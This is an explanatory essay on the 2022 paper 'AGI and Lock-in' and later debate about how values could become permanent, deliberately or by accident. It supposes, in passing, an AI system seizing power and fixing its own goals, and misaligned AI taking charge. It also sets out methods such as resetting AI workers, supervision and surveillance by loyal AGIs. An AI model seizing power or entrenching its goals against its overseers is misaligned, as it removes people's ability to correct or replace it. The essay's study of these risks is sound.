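# Deliberate and accidental value lock-in in "AGI and Lock-in"

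## What the paper claims and where intention comes in

Value lock-in is the idea that a civilisation could pass a point after which the values governing it hardly ever change again. Few regimes in history have come near this, because rulers die, their successors want other things, neighbours invade, and new technology makes new habits useful. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do everything relevant as well and as cheaply as a human, could remove most of these causes of change, so that almost any set of values could stay in force for millions of years. Most of the paper concerns an institution that somebody builds for that purpose, but a few passages describe values that become permanent without anyone planning it. The two possibilities are easy to confuse because the paper calls both "lock-in".

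Jess Riedel, a physicist, began the work some years earlier at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wrote about 50 pages, with some input from Carl Shulman, and left them unfinished on his website as *Value lock-in notes* (2021). Holden Karnofsky, who had argued in a series of essays that this century could be the most important in history, admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". He had no in-depth technical report to cite, only Riedel's informal notes. The philosopher William MacAskill, who was writing *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book on the moral importance of the long-term future, hoped somebody would finish Riedel's work so that he could cite it. Riedel had no time. Lukas Finnveden, then a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wrote the public version, as he told Future Matters,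 a newsletter on existential risk, in early 2023. Riedel and Shulman remained co-authors, and many of the ideas are Shulman's.

The paper's title page is dated October 2022. Forethought, the research organisation that hosts the paper, dates it 8 October 2022 on its page for Carl Shulman, and Finnveden posted a summary to the Effective Altruism Forum three weeks later. One web version has a release date of 12 October 2023, which cannot be the original date.

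### Five pictures of the future and three assertions

The argument starts from five things a person might believe about the next million years or more:

- **A.** Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years.
- **B.** Darwinian competition will spread intelligent life through the stars and drive it quickly towards maximal reproductive fitness.
- **C.** Moral reflection will reliably bring intelligent life to some particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
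- **D.** The choices of intelligent beings are so uncertain that nobody will ever be able to predict the next thousand years of them.
- **E.** A civilisation could hold many features of its society steady for millions or trillions of years, in many different shapes, so that early events decide which shape lasts.

Finnveden and colleagues defend E, which is a weaker claim than it looks because it is only about what could happen. Someone who accepts E can still think that extinction, Darwinian expansion or moral convergence will probably happen, and the authors allow that there are reasonable arguments for each. The only picture they call unlikely is D, permanent unpredictability. Moral convergence is the most difficult case for E. They concede that if every institution that kept doing philosophy would end up behaving in much the same way, whatever its starting point, then "many different shapes"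 would be true only of institutions that refused to do some of the thinking.

Three assertions support E, all conditional on AGI:

1. People could preserve a highly detailed specification of their values far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build AGI-based institutions that would very probably pursue those values, faithfully and competently, until an outside force stopped them or the values themselves called for a stop.
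3. Such an institution could keep going for millions of years at the least, and perhaps trillions, provided that most of the world's powers, counted by wealth and arms, joined in founding it and equipped it to fend off outside threats.

This list already involves intention. In the second assertion, somebody has to make the investment, and in the third, most of the world's powers have to agree on a project.

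### Why the argument is about feasibility

The AI in these assertions is roughly human-level. The argument does not rely on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because Finnveden and colleagues think it unnecessary and find human-level systems easier to reason about. They do not claim that lasting institutions would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, since AI with the right stabilising features might take longer to develop. They assume the technology that well-resourced actors could reasonably be expected to develop if they wanted stability and paid for it, rather than any technology that physics permits. They add that less advanced technology might be enough, perhaps AI well below human level in some areas.

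"AGI and Lock-in" only briefly discusses whether anyone will in fact do this. The gap between what could happen and what will happen is widest for alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Commenting on the forum post in which Finnveden and colleagues summarised the paper, Michael Plant noted that people worried about AI usually fear that alignment will fail, yet this worry seemed to require that it succeed. Finnveden replied that even the pessimists mostly grant that alignment is solvable with enough time and effort, but doubt that humanity will take the time. He was assuming, at least for the sake of argument, that it would. If alignment fails in practice, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, rather than a return to ordinary politics.

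Wei Dai, another commenter, questioned whether feasibility was worth arguing about at all. If the only workable method of lock-in destroyed 99% of the potential value of the universe, calling it "technologically feasible" would tell a reader very little without mentioning that loss. He immediately half withdrew the point, saying he already found it clear that lock-in was feasible if one accepted losing that much, but others might not. The objection still seems right about lock-in that somebody chooses, since that person can consider the loss and decline. It has less force where values settle as a by-product of other decisions, because nobody is then weighing the loss.

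Finnveden explained in Future Matters that he started with feasibility because it establishes how open the future is. If people could lock in almost any set of values, many different futures are possible, and it is worth thinking ahead about which one to want.

### What counts as lock-in

"AGI and Lock-in" defines an institution as very stable if an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course would give it a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. This observer knows far more than anyone alive but still treats the weather, or the exact DNA of future people, as random. A person with less knowledge can therefore be unsure whether an institution is very stable. Calling it "50% likely to be very stable" means there is an even chance that the observer would consider it very likely to last that long.

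A feature of the long-run future locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out, and afterwards the uncertainty is much smaller, with far fewer outcomes that have more than a trivial probability. "AGI and Lock-in" focuses on the case where the feature is the values of those who hold power. Global value lock-in happens when many sets of values were plausible outcomes beforehand, and afterwards all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. As an invented example, an observer might spread its probability across fifty moral codes today and put 99% on two of them a century later. Global value lock-in would then have happened at some point in that century. Lock-in need not be permanent, so one that lasted a billion years and ended when Earth's descendants met an alien civilisation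 would still count.

Older definitions of lock-in were based on ability. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), described existential catastrophe as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and in his usage lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* entry similarly describes values that "can no longer be altered". These definitions leave open who is unable to make the change, and AI makes that very hard to settle. Suppose an AI system commands a country's army and courts, and its makers gave it one overriding wish, to keep the constitution as written. It is physically able to amend the constitution but will never want to. Under a definition based on ability, someone has to decide whether it "cannot" or "will not" do so, though the future is the same either way. Finnveden told Future Matters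 that he saw no sense in drawing a strong distinction there, because stable AI preferences are a large part of how lock-in could come about.

MacAskill reached the same view in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he called this definition the best he knew of. He sees the central cases as those in which the powerful could change society but keep choosing not to. He also pointed out the definition's drawbacks. "Notable" uncertainty and "significantly" reduced uncertainty have no agreed thresholds, so there is no clear line between lock-in and ordinary path-dependence, the general tendency of early events to shape later ones. The definition also doesn't require anything in particular to persist. If it matters for the very long run whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence, the moment that settles the contest can be a lock-in event,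 even if the winner's system of government later changes beyond recognition.

### A definition with no one in it

Neither definition refers to anyone's purpose. "AGI and Lock-in" gives human extinction as its first example of a lock-in event, and a large enough asteroid could cause that. In its other example, many independent groups send waves of settlers into space in different directions, until coordinating them all becomes permanently infeasible. This rules out any future in which one authority or agreement covers everyone, even if no one wanted that outcome and each group was only looking for a new home.

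Ord's earlier scheme classified permanent dystopias by what people want. According to Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in risks, he distinguished worlds that nobody wants but people cannot coordinate to change, worlds that a small group enforces on the rest, and worlds that people mistakenly want. The definition in *AGI and Lock-in* leaves out what people want, so it can cover both an asteroid and a dictator.

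Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of defining lock-in this broadly. Their definition covers both someone's rash decision to fix a current best guess about how society should look and a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it is still willing to. The thoughtful society may never have tried to make anything permanent. Its values are stable because its members have already heard the arguments. So lock-in isn't necessarily bad, whether it is accidental or deliberate.

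### Where the two cases sit in the text

Sections 4 to 8 of "AGI and Lock-in", about half of the document, are mostly about deliberate lock-in. They discuss in turn how an institution with ample resources that wants to last could store its values, align AI systems with them, keep those systems from drifting, survive natural disasters and hold off opponents.

Two short earlier passages give a different picture. In section 0.4, Finnveden and colleagues say they are not claiming that extreme stability would necessarily take a lot of dedicated effort, and they suggest that under certain conditions the world's values might stabilise by default. In section 2.2, they describe a society that gradually grows more stable, perhaps with no sharp point at which lock-in happens. The later sections describe detailed mechanisms to show that stability is feasible at least under those conditions, but they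 say these mechanisms may prove unnecessary in practice.

An exchange on the forum shows how much the builder's prominence depends on a guess about AI design. Jim Buhler asked whether lock-in would be the default, with no special institution needed, if an AGI kept its goals cleanly separate from everything else it learned. Finnveden agreed that this would make the section on drift mostly irrelevant, since preserving the goals would only require storing one file safely. He had mostly been imagining the harder case, in which an AI's values are tangled up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be.

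This report uses "deliberate" and "accidental" to label this contrast between passages; *AGI and Lock-in* does not classify lock-ins this way. A lock-in is deliberate if some actor aimed at it and built institutions to secure it, and accidental if nobody aimed at it and it arose as a side effect of other choices or conditions. Formation Research uses the same words but ties them to human intention. Under that definition, if an AI system seized power and fixed its own goals in place against everyone's wishes, the lock-in would be accidental. Calling it deliberate seems better, because the system would be doing much what a human dictator would do, by much the same means.

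Some futures are neither clearly deliberate nor clearly accidental lock-in. In the discussion below Finnveden and colleagues' summary, a reader suggested that rivalry among several powers might prevent lock-in. Finnveden agreed that it could, but he also saw two ways such a world might settle. The powers might jointly set up a compromise institution, which would be clearly deliberate. Or each might make only itself stable, perhaps because defence had become much easier than attack, and their dealings with one another would become very predictable. In that second world, every government would have a plan for its own territory without any of them having planned the world as a whole. Finnveden said that arguing for either outcome was not a focus of the paper.

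By the time he spoke to Future Matters, Finnveden did not think "lock-in", as he and his co-authors had defined it, was a useful category for sorting good futures from bad. He thought it would be a huge tragedy if a small group imposed its favourite values on everyone for ever, but institutions that make such a seizure of power difficult, or that preserve some human rights, are also stable and could be very good. He wanted finer distinctions between kinds of stability and kinds of government. He and his co-authors had studied extreme cases, such as the all-powerful institution in the later sections, because they are "unusually easy to analyze" and show what is feasible. He doubted that most of the decisions that matter lie at that end of the spectrum. The number of pages each case receives is therefore a poor guide to how likely he and his co-authors thought it was.

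## The engineering argument for deliberate lock-in

Suppose that some years after AGI arrives, one military power dominates the world and wants its constitution, which may be long and complicated, to stay in force for good. MacAskill used this scenario in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* to condense the case for deliberate lock-in. The power would do four things:

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has its enforcement as a goal.
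2. Give that AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might run the country itself, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear.
3. Keep copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places.
4. Reload the original AGI to check that the working systems, which go on learning, still have the goals they started with.

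MacAskill compared the last step to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution requires.

The plan depends on claims about information storage, defence against outside threats, alignment and value drift. Finnveden and colleagues call the arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less certain about alignment and drift, where they know of no credible objection to total stability but cannot show that they have found every way an AI system's values might change.

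### Storing values

A written constitution can survive for centuries, but its readers have to decide what it means in cases its writers never imagined. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a moral problem created by new technology, because they recorded too little of their views. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind instead, since a mind can judge new cases. It could be a whole-brain emulation, a working digital copy of a particular human brain. Failing that, it could be an AGI that had spent a long time asking the founders how to interpret their values in difficult cases, and that kept a large archive about them to predict what they would have said. The mind could preserve a broad goal, such as making decisions democratically, or the wishes of one group.

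A digital mind is a long string of bits, and hardware occasionally flips a bit randomly. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of each bit and use the majority value. The chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, and more efficient error-correcting codes give the same protection with less storage. Redundancy also protects calculations. Finnveden and colleagues cite results going back to the mathematician John von Neumann, according to which a computer can reliably carry out *w* operations by performing a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*, which is manageable even when *w* is huge.

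The economist Philip Trammell, commenting on the forum summary by Finnveden and colleagues, did not find this conclusive. He pointed out that however many copies a civilisation keeps, an error becomes likely over a long enough period. He asked how much larger a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would have to become for the chance of an error over a billion years to fall below 1%.

Finnveden's calculation starts from a failure rate for computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ errors per bit per day, which is probably pessimistic because other kinds of storage are less volatile. In his scheme, the computer takes a majority vote among the copies of each bit once a day and resets any copy that disagrees. An error then lasts only if most of the copies flip on the same day, which could happen on any of the 3.65 × 10¹¹ days in a billion years.

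| Copies of each bit | Chance per day that the majority flips | Result over a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | A given bit survives with a probability of about 0.4% |
| 3 | 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² ≈ 7 × 10⁻²² | A given bit fails with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which still means over a million errors in the petabyte |
| 5 | 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³² | The whole petabyte survives with a probability of about 99.99% |

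The multipliers 3 and 10 are the numbers of ways to choose two copies out of three and three copies out of five. A single copy survives with probability exp(−1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ × 3.65 × 10¹¹), or roughly exp(−5.5).

Voting within one machine can't protect data if an earthquake destroys the machine, so Finnveden added complete backups at five sites. He assumed that each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its copy on any day, or about one loss every three years, and that someone replaces a lost copy within a day. The probability of all five sites failing on any given day would then be 10⁻¹⁵, and the data would have about a 99.96% chance of surviving a billion years. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. The combined risk of voting errors and of losing all five sites is about 0.05%, well within Trammell's limit.

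The calculation assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old hardware. A hard drive left alone for a billion years might lose its magnetism, and error correction could not restore it. The calculation also multiplies the five 0.1% chances together, which is valid only if a loss at one site makes losses at the others no more likely. A war or a faulty software update could hit all five at once. The calculation therefore covers random decay but not worldwide catastrophe or sabotage, which Finnveden and colleagues treat separately.

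Trammell objected that if 24 of every 25 units of storage hold spare copies, a civilisation that insists on stability might lose out to rivals that don't. Even a civilisation with no rivals might accept some risk of drift in return for ten times the usable storage. Finnveden agreed that multiplying every bit by 25 would be a big handicap, but replied that an institution would need to do this only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers. He also suspected that stability might help in a conflict, because random errors could work like cancer, splitting a civilisation into factions that a united enemy could easily conquer. He expected a civilisation without rivals to have so many resources that it could satisfy modest values and still have plenty left for safety. If its values were more demanding, it would care most about the resources of distant space, and therefore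 about still having the same values when it got there. The exceptions were values that discount the future, or by which the most likely kinds of drift wouldn't be very bad. Protecting only the crucial files seems enough to answer the objection about storage, since one mind is a tiny part of what a civilisation records.

Formation Research accepts the claim about error correction and considers such correction dangerous, because human regimes have at least varied from one leader to the next. It has suggested looking for ways to make a digital ruler's memory less reliable, though it concedes that this would probably make the system worse at other things too.

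### An easier alignment problem

Preserving a mind perfectly helps the founders only if it has the right goal. "AGI and Lock-in" defines an aligned system as one that pursues the institution's goal at least as well as a very competent and motivated human would, and that fails only by accident, never in order to undermine the institution. Brain emulations would carry over human goals in great detail, but each copy of a person might put its own happiness first, and human values drift. Finnveden and colleagues therefore concentrate on newly designed AI, which they expect to come sooner and to give its designers more control.

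Many researchers think that aligning such systems could be very difficult. Finnveden and colleagues cite their arguments but reply that the founders of a lasting institution would face a simpler version of the problem. Their AI would only need to be about as capable as a human, so nobody would have to control a mind far smarter than their own. It also wouldn't have to outperform unaligned AI, because a dominant institution could ban unaligned systems and then spend as much time and money as it liked on understanding its own AI.

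The AI's values also need only be close to the founders' values. Founders who distrust future generations might prefer an AGI that shares most of their values to a long line of human heirs who each change something, since the AGI would never have to hand over power again. Likewise, an AGI that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction would be acceptable even if it misjudged borderline cases, as long as it stopped all the flagrant violations and rarely interfered with ordinary life. Finnveden and colleagues think people could probably solve the simpler problem of getting an AGI's values approximately right, given enough time and investment.

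However, an institution can ban its competitors only after it has won. Until then, anyone who relies on slow, well-understood AI may lose to a rival who doesn't. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that if people deploy AGI widely before solving alignment, there may be no time to solve it afterwards.

Michael Plant objected that the argument needs alignment to succeed, while pessimists expect it to fail. He added that the pessimists also doubt anyone could correct a wayward AGI by turning it off and on again, which is roughly how Finnveden and colleagues propose to prevent drift. Finnveden answered by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, who wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work. Yudkowsky thinks the lethal problem is having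 to succeed on the first critical try without that textbook. A secure institution could make as many attempts as it liked, so his pessimism is compatible with the claim that lock-in is feasible. But a reset is useful only if the original system was loyal, because restarting an AGI that had the wrong goal from the beginning would restore that goal.

### Keeping values from drifting

Error correction protects stored data and makes programs run as written, but it cannot prevent changes that come from a program running correctly. An AGI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and if its values are not separate from the rest of its thinking, new facts may shift them. Goals also rely on concepts, so a constitution that protects "persons" might come to protect something quite different if the AGI's idea of a person changed.

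Finnveden and colleagues would give as little power as possible to systems that have been acting and learning for a long time. When a hard or important case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original AGI and asks it to judge. This copy has had no chance to drift, but it needs a briefing, which could sway it. So the institution starts many copies, gives them the evidence and arguments in different orders, lets them advise on how to brief further copies, and has them discuss the answer.

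The institution can frequently reset systems with everyday jobs to a tested state. For jobs that require long experience, a less experienced system can supervise the one doing the work. The supervisor may not be able to judge every decision, but it can block a catastrophic one. The institution would also keep testing its systems in simulations and inspecting their internal computations for signs that their goals had changed. If the systems' goals drift in effectively random ways, many systems with slightly different backgrounds can decide independently and follow the majority.

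William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse described a simpler version in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the decisions that very rapid technological progress would force on society. A regime could save one version of an AI model that it knew to be completely loyal, and keep replacing its AI workers with new copies of that version. Each replacement would erase what the workers had learned, so Finnveden and colleagues add supervision for jobs that need experience.

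Resets and votes do not determine what should count as drift. A judge that changes its mind after learning something may have been corrupted, or it may have understood the case better. Finnveden and colleagues suggest some warning signs. A less informed copy, given a fair summary of the new reasoning, might be confident that the reasoning breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken. Or the copies' verdicts might depend on the order in which they heard the arguments, which they would consider irrelevant. Finnveden and colleagues expect that the institution could usually find the cause and adjust the design. Otherwise, it could keep its systems away from the troublesome argument and choose an option that is certainly not disastrous, even if it isn't the best. It could also forbid philosophical inquiry altogether, so that even incoherent values would last because nobody examined them. It could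 stop technological progress too, though it might then be unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

Wei Dai doubted that these precautions would catch the worst errors. Suppose that a civilisation has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, and fills its territory with "hedonium", material designed to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument for a new design that seems twice as efficient. But the argument exploits a reasoning flaw common among the civilisation's AI systems, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. Majority voting wouldn't prevent the mistake if most of the voters had the same flaw. Locking in one exact design of hedonium wouldn't be safe either, because that design might already be flawed, and a bad argument could still mislead the civilisation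 about how to make the most of it. Dai could not see how to build a filter that would reliably block all such reasoning.

In the forum discussion, Finnveden broadly agreed with this for civilisations that want to keep thinking about their values. For them, he said, the argument shows only that they could remove other sources of instability. It would help to repeat the reasoning under many conditions and have many people and AI systems review it. His best guess was that a competent, open-minded civilisation with unlimited time would probably get things right, at least where a right answer is well defined. He was more pessimistic about one that felt strongly attached to its current views. As for the filter, he thought an institution could manage by being "unreasonably conservative", though he added that this seemed a bad idea. Most of its AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on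 engineering, and none would do anything resembling ethics.

Jess Riedel asked whether Dai was really questioning that lock-in is desirable, since the paper mainly argues that it is feasible. Dai replied that feasibility means little without knowing the expected downside. He also asked whether an institution could stop philosophy while continuing with technology, because using a new technology safely often involves philosophical questions. Finnveden's division of labour doesn't solve this problem, since the engineers would still have to decide how to use what they invented. An institution that wants to rule out this kind of error may therefore have to give up much of its technological progress.

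Finnveden and colleagues are "especially confident" that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation. More generally, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

"AGI and Lock-in" concedes that institutions that kept doing philosophy might all end up behaving alike, which would further limit what an institution could lock in. This could happen if there are moral facts for careful thinkers to discover, or if agents in distant parts of a very large universe have reason to take one another's values into account, an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

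"AGI and Lock-in" also warns that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would be seriously wrong if applied to human minds, and might be wrong for AI systems that can suffer. It discusses these methods anyway, partly because unscrupulous founders might use them.

### Disasters and opponents

Ord put the risk that natural disasters destroy human civilisation at around 1 in 10,000 per century, which at a constant rate means one disaster every million years on average. Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to do better. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people everywhere mainly because the dust blocks sunlight for years and crops fail, whereas machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy. Machines would also be immune to germs. Computer viruses might affect them, but error correction would remove most of the copying mistakes that let biological viruses evolve, and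 the institution could stop people from designing new ones. The ageing sun will kill complex life on Earth in one to two billion years, so an institution meant to last longer would have to settle other solar systems. Its colonies could keep the same stored values, along with an agreed procedure for resolving differences when they met.

"AGI and Lock-in" considers how what it calls a dominant institution could withstand human opponents. Such an institution has uncontested military and economic power, tries to keep that power, and can produce any number of reliably aligned AI systems. Those systems would do all the essential work, from commanding the army to producing energy, so a strike or mutiny could not bring the institution down. Opponents would have to do something actively harmful, and the institution could assign a loyal AGI to watch each of them.

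"AGI and Lock-in" uses 2022 prices to estimate the cost of round-the-clock surveillance. Eight high-end AI chips then rented for about $10 an hour and together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, surveillance would cost nearly $90,000 a year per person, far more than most people earn. The argument therefore relies on cheaper computing and on AGI making the world much richer. Computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade.

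Much less surveillance might be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop others from acquiring extremely destructive weapons and from escaping into space to build a rival civilisation. It could let the population change the system by voting while making revolution impossible. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about hacking, because a world with highly centralised power might be open to attacks that would do less damage in a decentralised one. MacAskill pointed out in Forethought's essay that a dictator might not need surveillance at all if most future citizens were AI systems designed to support the regime.

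Alien civilisations are the main exception, since they could already be stronger than the institution at first contact. If defence is much easier than attack in space, the institution could keep the territory it already occupied. Otherwise, Finnveden and colleagues say, the outcome is hard to predict. Robin Hanson, an economist who has modelled the spread of alien civilisations, argued in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that any power dominating Earth's civilisation would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so "forever" was not at issue. Finnveden and colleagues likewise expect billions of years to pass before first contact. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they consider the arguments robust enough to support a probability of at least 20%.

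### Lock-in without a world power

Hanson's other objection was that one power is unlikely to take over the world. He thought that only a sudden, runaway advance by a single AI system came close to explaining how this could happen, and he doubted there would be one. His objection makes a dominant institution less likely, but it doesn't affect what such an institution could do if it existed. The institution might also be founded by agreement, as in the paper's third assertion, where most of the world's powers set it up together.

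MacAskill argued in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that the same method could work without a world power. A single country could have an AGI enforce its constitution at home. The arrangement could last indefinitely if the country later dominated the world or kept a stable share of global power.

Two countries could also bind themselves to a treaty by making all their military and police AI systems loyal to it. Both might want this to avoid the losses of war or economic conflict. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse add the option of a third-party "treaty bot" that enforces the terms on both sides. They note that such an agreement could persist even if both countries came to regret it.

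Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI systems with chosen goals could solve a general problem of commitment, in which rivals who would all gain from a compromise cannot trust one another to honour it later. For a treaty to work this way, each country would have to verify that the other's systems were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill expects this to become possible, at least in principle, as researchers get better at understanding what an AI system's weights represent. But each government would also have to let its rival inspect the systems that run its army, and might refuse even if the inspection were technically easy.

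## How values could become permanent without a plan

Every arrangement in the engineering argument needs a founder who wants permanence and will commit resources to it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the world's values might also become permanent without a founder if four conditions all held, a combination they call "not very unlikely".

The first condition is technological maturity, which here means that a civilisation has invented every technology that could cause a large shift in power. Until then, inventions keep changing which values are advantageous. For example, farming brought people together in larger groups, where hierarchies worked better, and people who had valued equality probably came to accept rank. Once no such technologies are left to invent, this kind of change would stop.

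Human immortality would reduce the change in values that comes from one generation replacing another. It wouldn't stop people from changing their minds, however. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson cites the record of long-lived organisations as a reason to doubt that a long life does much to keep anyone's values from changing.

The third condition is a cheap and reliable way to align AGI with any goal. At present, people have to act through officials, soldiers and heirs who have wishes of their own, so the original aims shift as others carry them out. AI systems that kept exactly the goals their owners chose would prevent this shift.

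Finally, AI systems would have to be equally good at gathering money, knowledge and military strength whatever their ultimate goals. Among humans, values affect who wins. A monarchy may be steadier if its subjects hold religious beliefs that justify the king, because those beliefs counter their egalitarian instincts, and this gives the beliefs an advantage. An AI system could simply have the goal of keeping the king on his throne and wouldn't need the religion. If AI systems could hold any goal this directly, no set of values would drive out another by being more useful.

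This last condition seems the least likely of the four to hold. Two AI systems may be equally skilled, but one whose only goal is to expand can reinvest all its resources, while one that aims for people to live well must devote some to their welfare. The conditions also don't rule out war between equally capable powers, which one side could win through luck or size.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how space settlement could make a distribution of power permanent without anyone planning it. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets one can keep it indefinitely. A finders-keepers rule would preserve the advantage of the groups that are strongest when settlement begins, while an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. The officials who chose the rule would largely determine the long-run balance of power,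 even though they might not be thinking about it. MacAskill thinks the choice could come surprisingly soon after AI starts to speed up technological progress, since launching small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. Secure borders would only fix who has power, though, because the owners of a star system could still change their values.

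### Values that protect themselves

New technology could also make a change of mind less likely. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks people will probably be able to choose the preferences of their biological children as well. He cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works in the same way, it could end when people start to design their successors. If enough parents chose preferences that were decent by the standards of the day, they might freeze those standards without intending to.

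Adults might also edit their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot could choose to become so certain of his faith that no evidence would change his mind, and a party loyalist could make her loyalty irrevocable to prove its depth. MacAskill thinks the practice might spread well beyond extremists, because communities could press their members to adopt an unshakeable horror of views the community finds repugnant. Some edits would remove any reason to reverse them, as when someone comes to want both to obey a certain teacher and to keep wanting this.

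An AGI with cleanly separated goals would be similarly hard to change. In a comment on the forum summary by Finnveden and colleagues, Jim Buhler suggested that this would make lock-in the default, except for an AGI that valued being open to correction or was uncertain about its own goals. Finnveden replied that most of the paper beyond the section on drift would still matter to anyone who doubted that stable AGI systems could lead to worldwide lock-in. That seems right, because Buhler's default applies to one system at a time. If a million AI systems each had different fixed goals, each would be predictable, but no one might be able to predict which of them would end up in power.

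Clean separation would preserve bad goals as faithfully as good ones. Finnveden and colleagues don't discuss whether lasting institutions would follow if misaligned AI systems took charge. They do note that people could avoid such a takeover by agreeing not to build those systems. Any resulting lock-in would be accidental on the human side, even if the AI systems secured it deliberately, because no person would have chosen the values that training happened to produce.

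### Stability bought a little at a time

People may also build lasting institutions for short-term reasons. AGI could think much faster than humans, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the social and technological changes that lead to wars and shifts of power to speed up too. They cite Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, about an economy of brain emulations, in which a typical emulation may experience a thousand years in one calendar year. At that rate, a human leader's remaining forty years of life would span forty thousand years of the emulations' experience. Just to survive and keep some influence until a natural death, such a leader might have to make society far more stable than it would otherwise be.

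Much of the work of making a society stable would be in the initial setup. Leaders might have to create central enforcement of international agreements, or reorganise governments so that someone can continually vet the essential AI systems. After that, making society ten or a hundred times more stable might take little extra effort, though Finnveden and colleagues add that other factors could make each further gain harder. MacAskill thinks self-interest would be motive enough in any case, particularly if the technology that makes power last also lets its holders live indefinitely.

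A dominant government could at first invest only enough to expect a few decades of stability, then use those decades to learn how to get a few centuries. It could also put off choosing which values to keep. A group reluctant to commit itself might first make society safe from war and collapse, then spend hundreds of years discussing what to do with the future. Its members might gradually become so confident in their conclusions that they would be very unlikely ever to move far from them. Finnveden and colleagues point out that there might then be no single moment at which lock-in happened. The group could be all of humanity, or a few people who hold power over everyone else.

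MacAskill calls this kind of process "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they stay in power for 10 years. They use those 10 years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. They can also entrench more over time, starting with their own positions and extending to particular laws. The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for indefinite control, and MacAskill thinks reaching escape velocity is probably already possible.

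If each term in the example is twice as long as the one before, seventeen terms cover more than a million years. But if the leaders have a 90% chance of surviving each term, their chance of surviving all seventeen is only about 17%. If instead the risk of failure starts at 10% and halves every term, they have about an 81% chance of never failing, however many terms follow. Longer terms are therefore not enough unless the risk per term also keeps shrinking, even as the terms grow to thousands of years.

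MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, wrote that bad forms of lock-in could arise this way without anyone starting from a grand long-term plan. He also proposed using the same dynamic for good. The country leading in AI might pause development for a month, find that it needed longer to think, and extend the pause. Or it might invite every country to a one-month constitutional convention, which could adopt a constitution for a year and then renegotiate it.

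Jacob Watts, commenting on the post, distinguished leaders who entrench themselves from participants in a pause or a convention. The leaders want the same thing throughout, and power helps them get more power. The participants' motives are changing, so it is less clear why one extension should lead to a longer one. Watts also thought that conventions whose constitutions last longer each time, first a month and then a year, looked like a gradual slide into lock-in. An expiry date gives some protection against this, but only while the people renegotiating are really willing to choose something else.

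A series of short, intended steps can lead to accidental lock-in, if deliberate lock-in requires someone to aim at the lock-in itself. For example, a government may take emergency powers for ten years, and its successors may renew them for their own reasons until nobody can remove them. People then intended every step but not the permanence. If a ruler meant from the start to keep renewing the powers for as long as possible, the lock-in would be deliberate. To tell these cases apart, it would help to know whether the people involved would have refused permanent power if offered it at the start.

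Leaders may not stay ignorant of where the chain leads, however. MacAskill expects those in power to have superintelligent advisers who tell them that they can stay in power for as long as they like, and how to do it. A leader who renews after hearing that is choosing lock-in, so many chains that begin by accident might end in deliberate lock-in.

### A small chance every year

Finnveden and colleagues argue, without relying on any particular mechanism, that a society with some fixed probability of entering a stable state each year should be expected to end up in one eventually. With a yearly probability *p*, the chance that this has happened within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance would be 63% after 1,000 years and 99% after 5,000. Even a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 would make the outcome practically certain within a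 million years.

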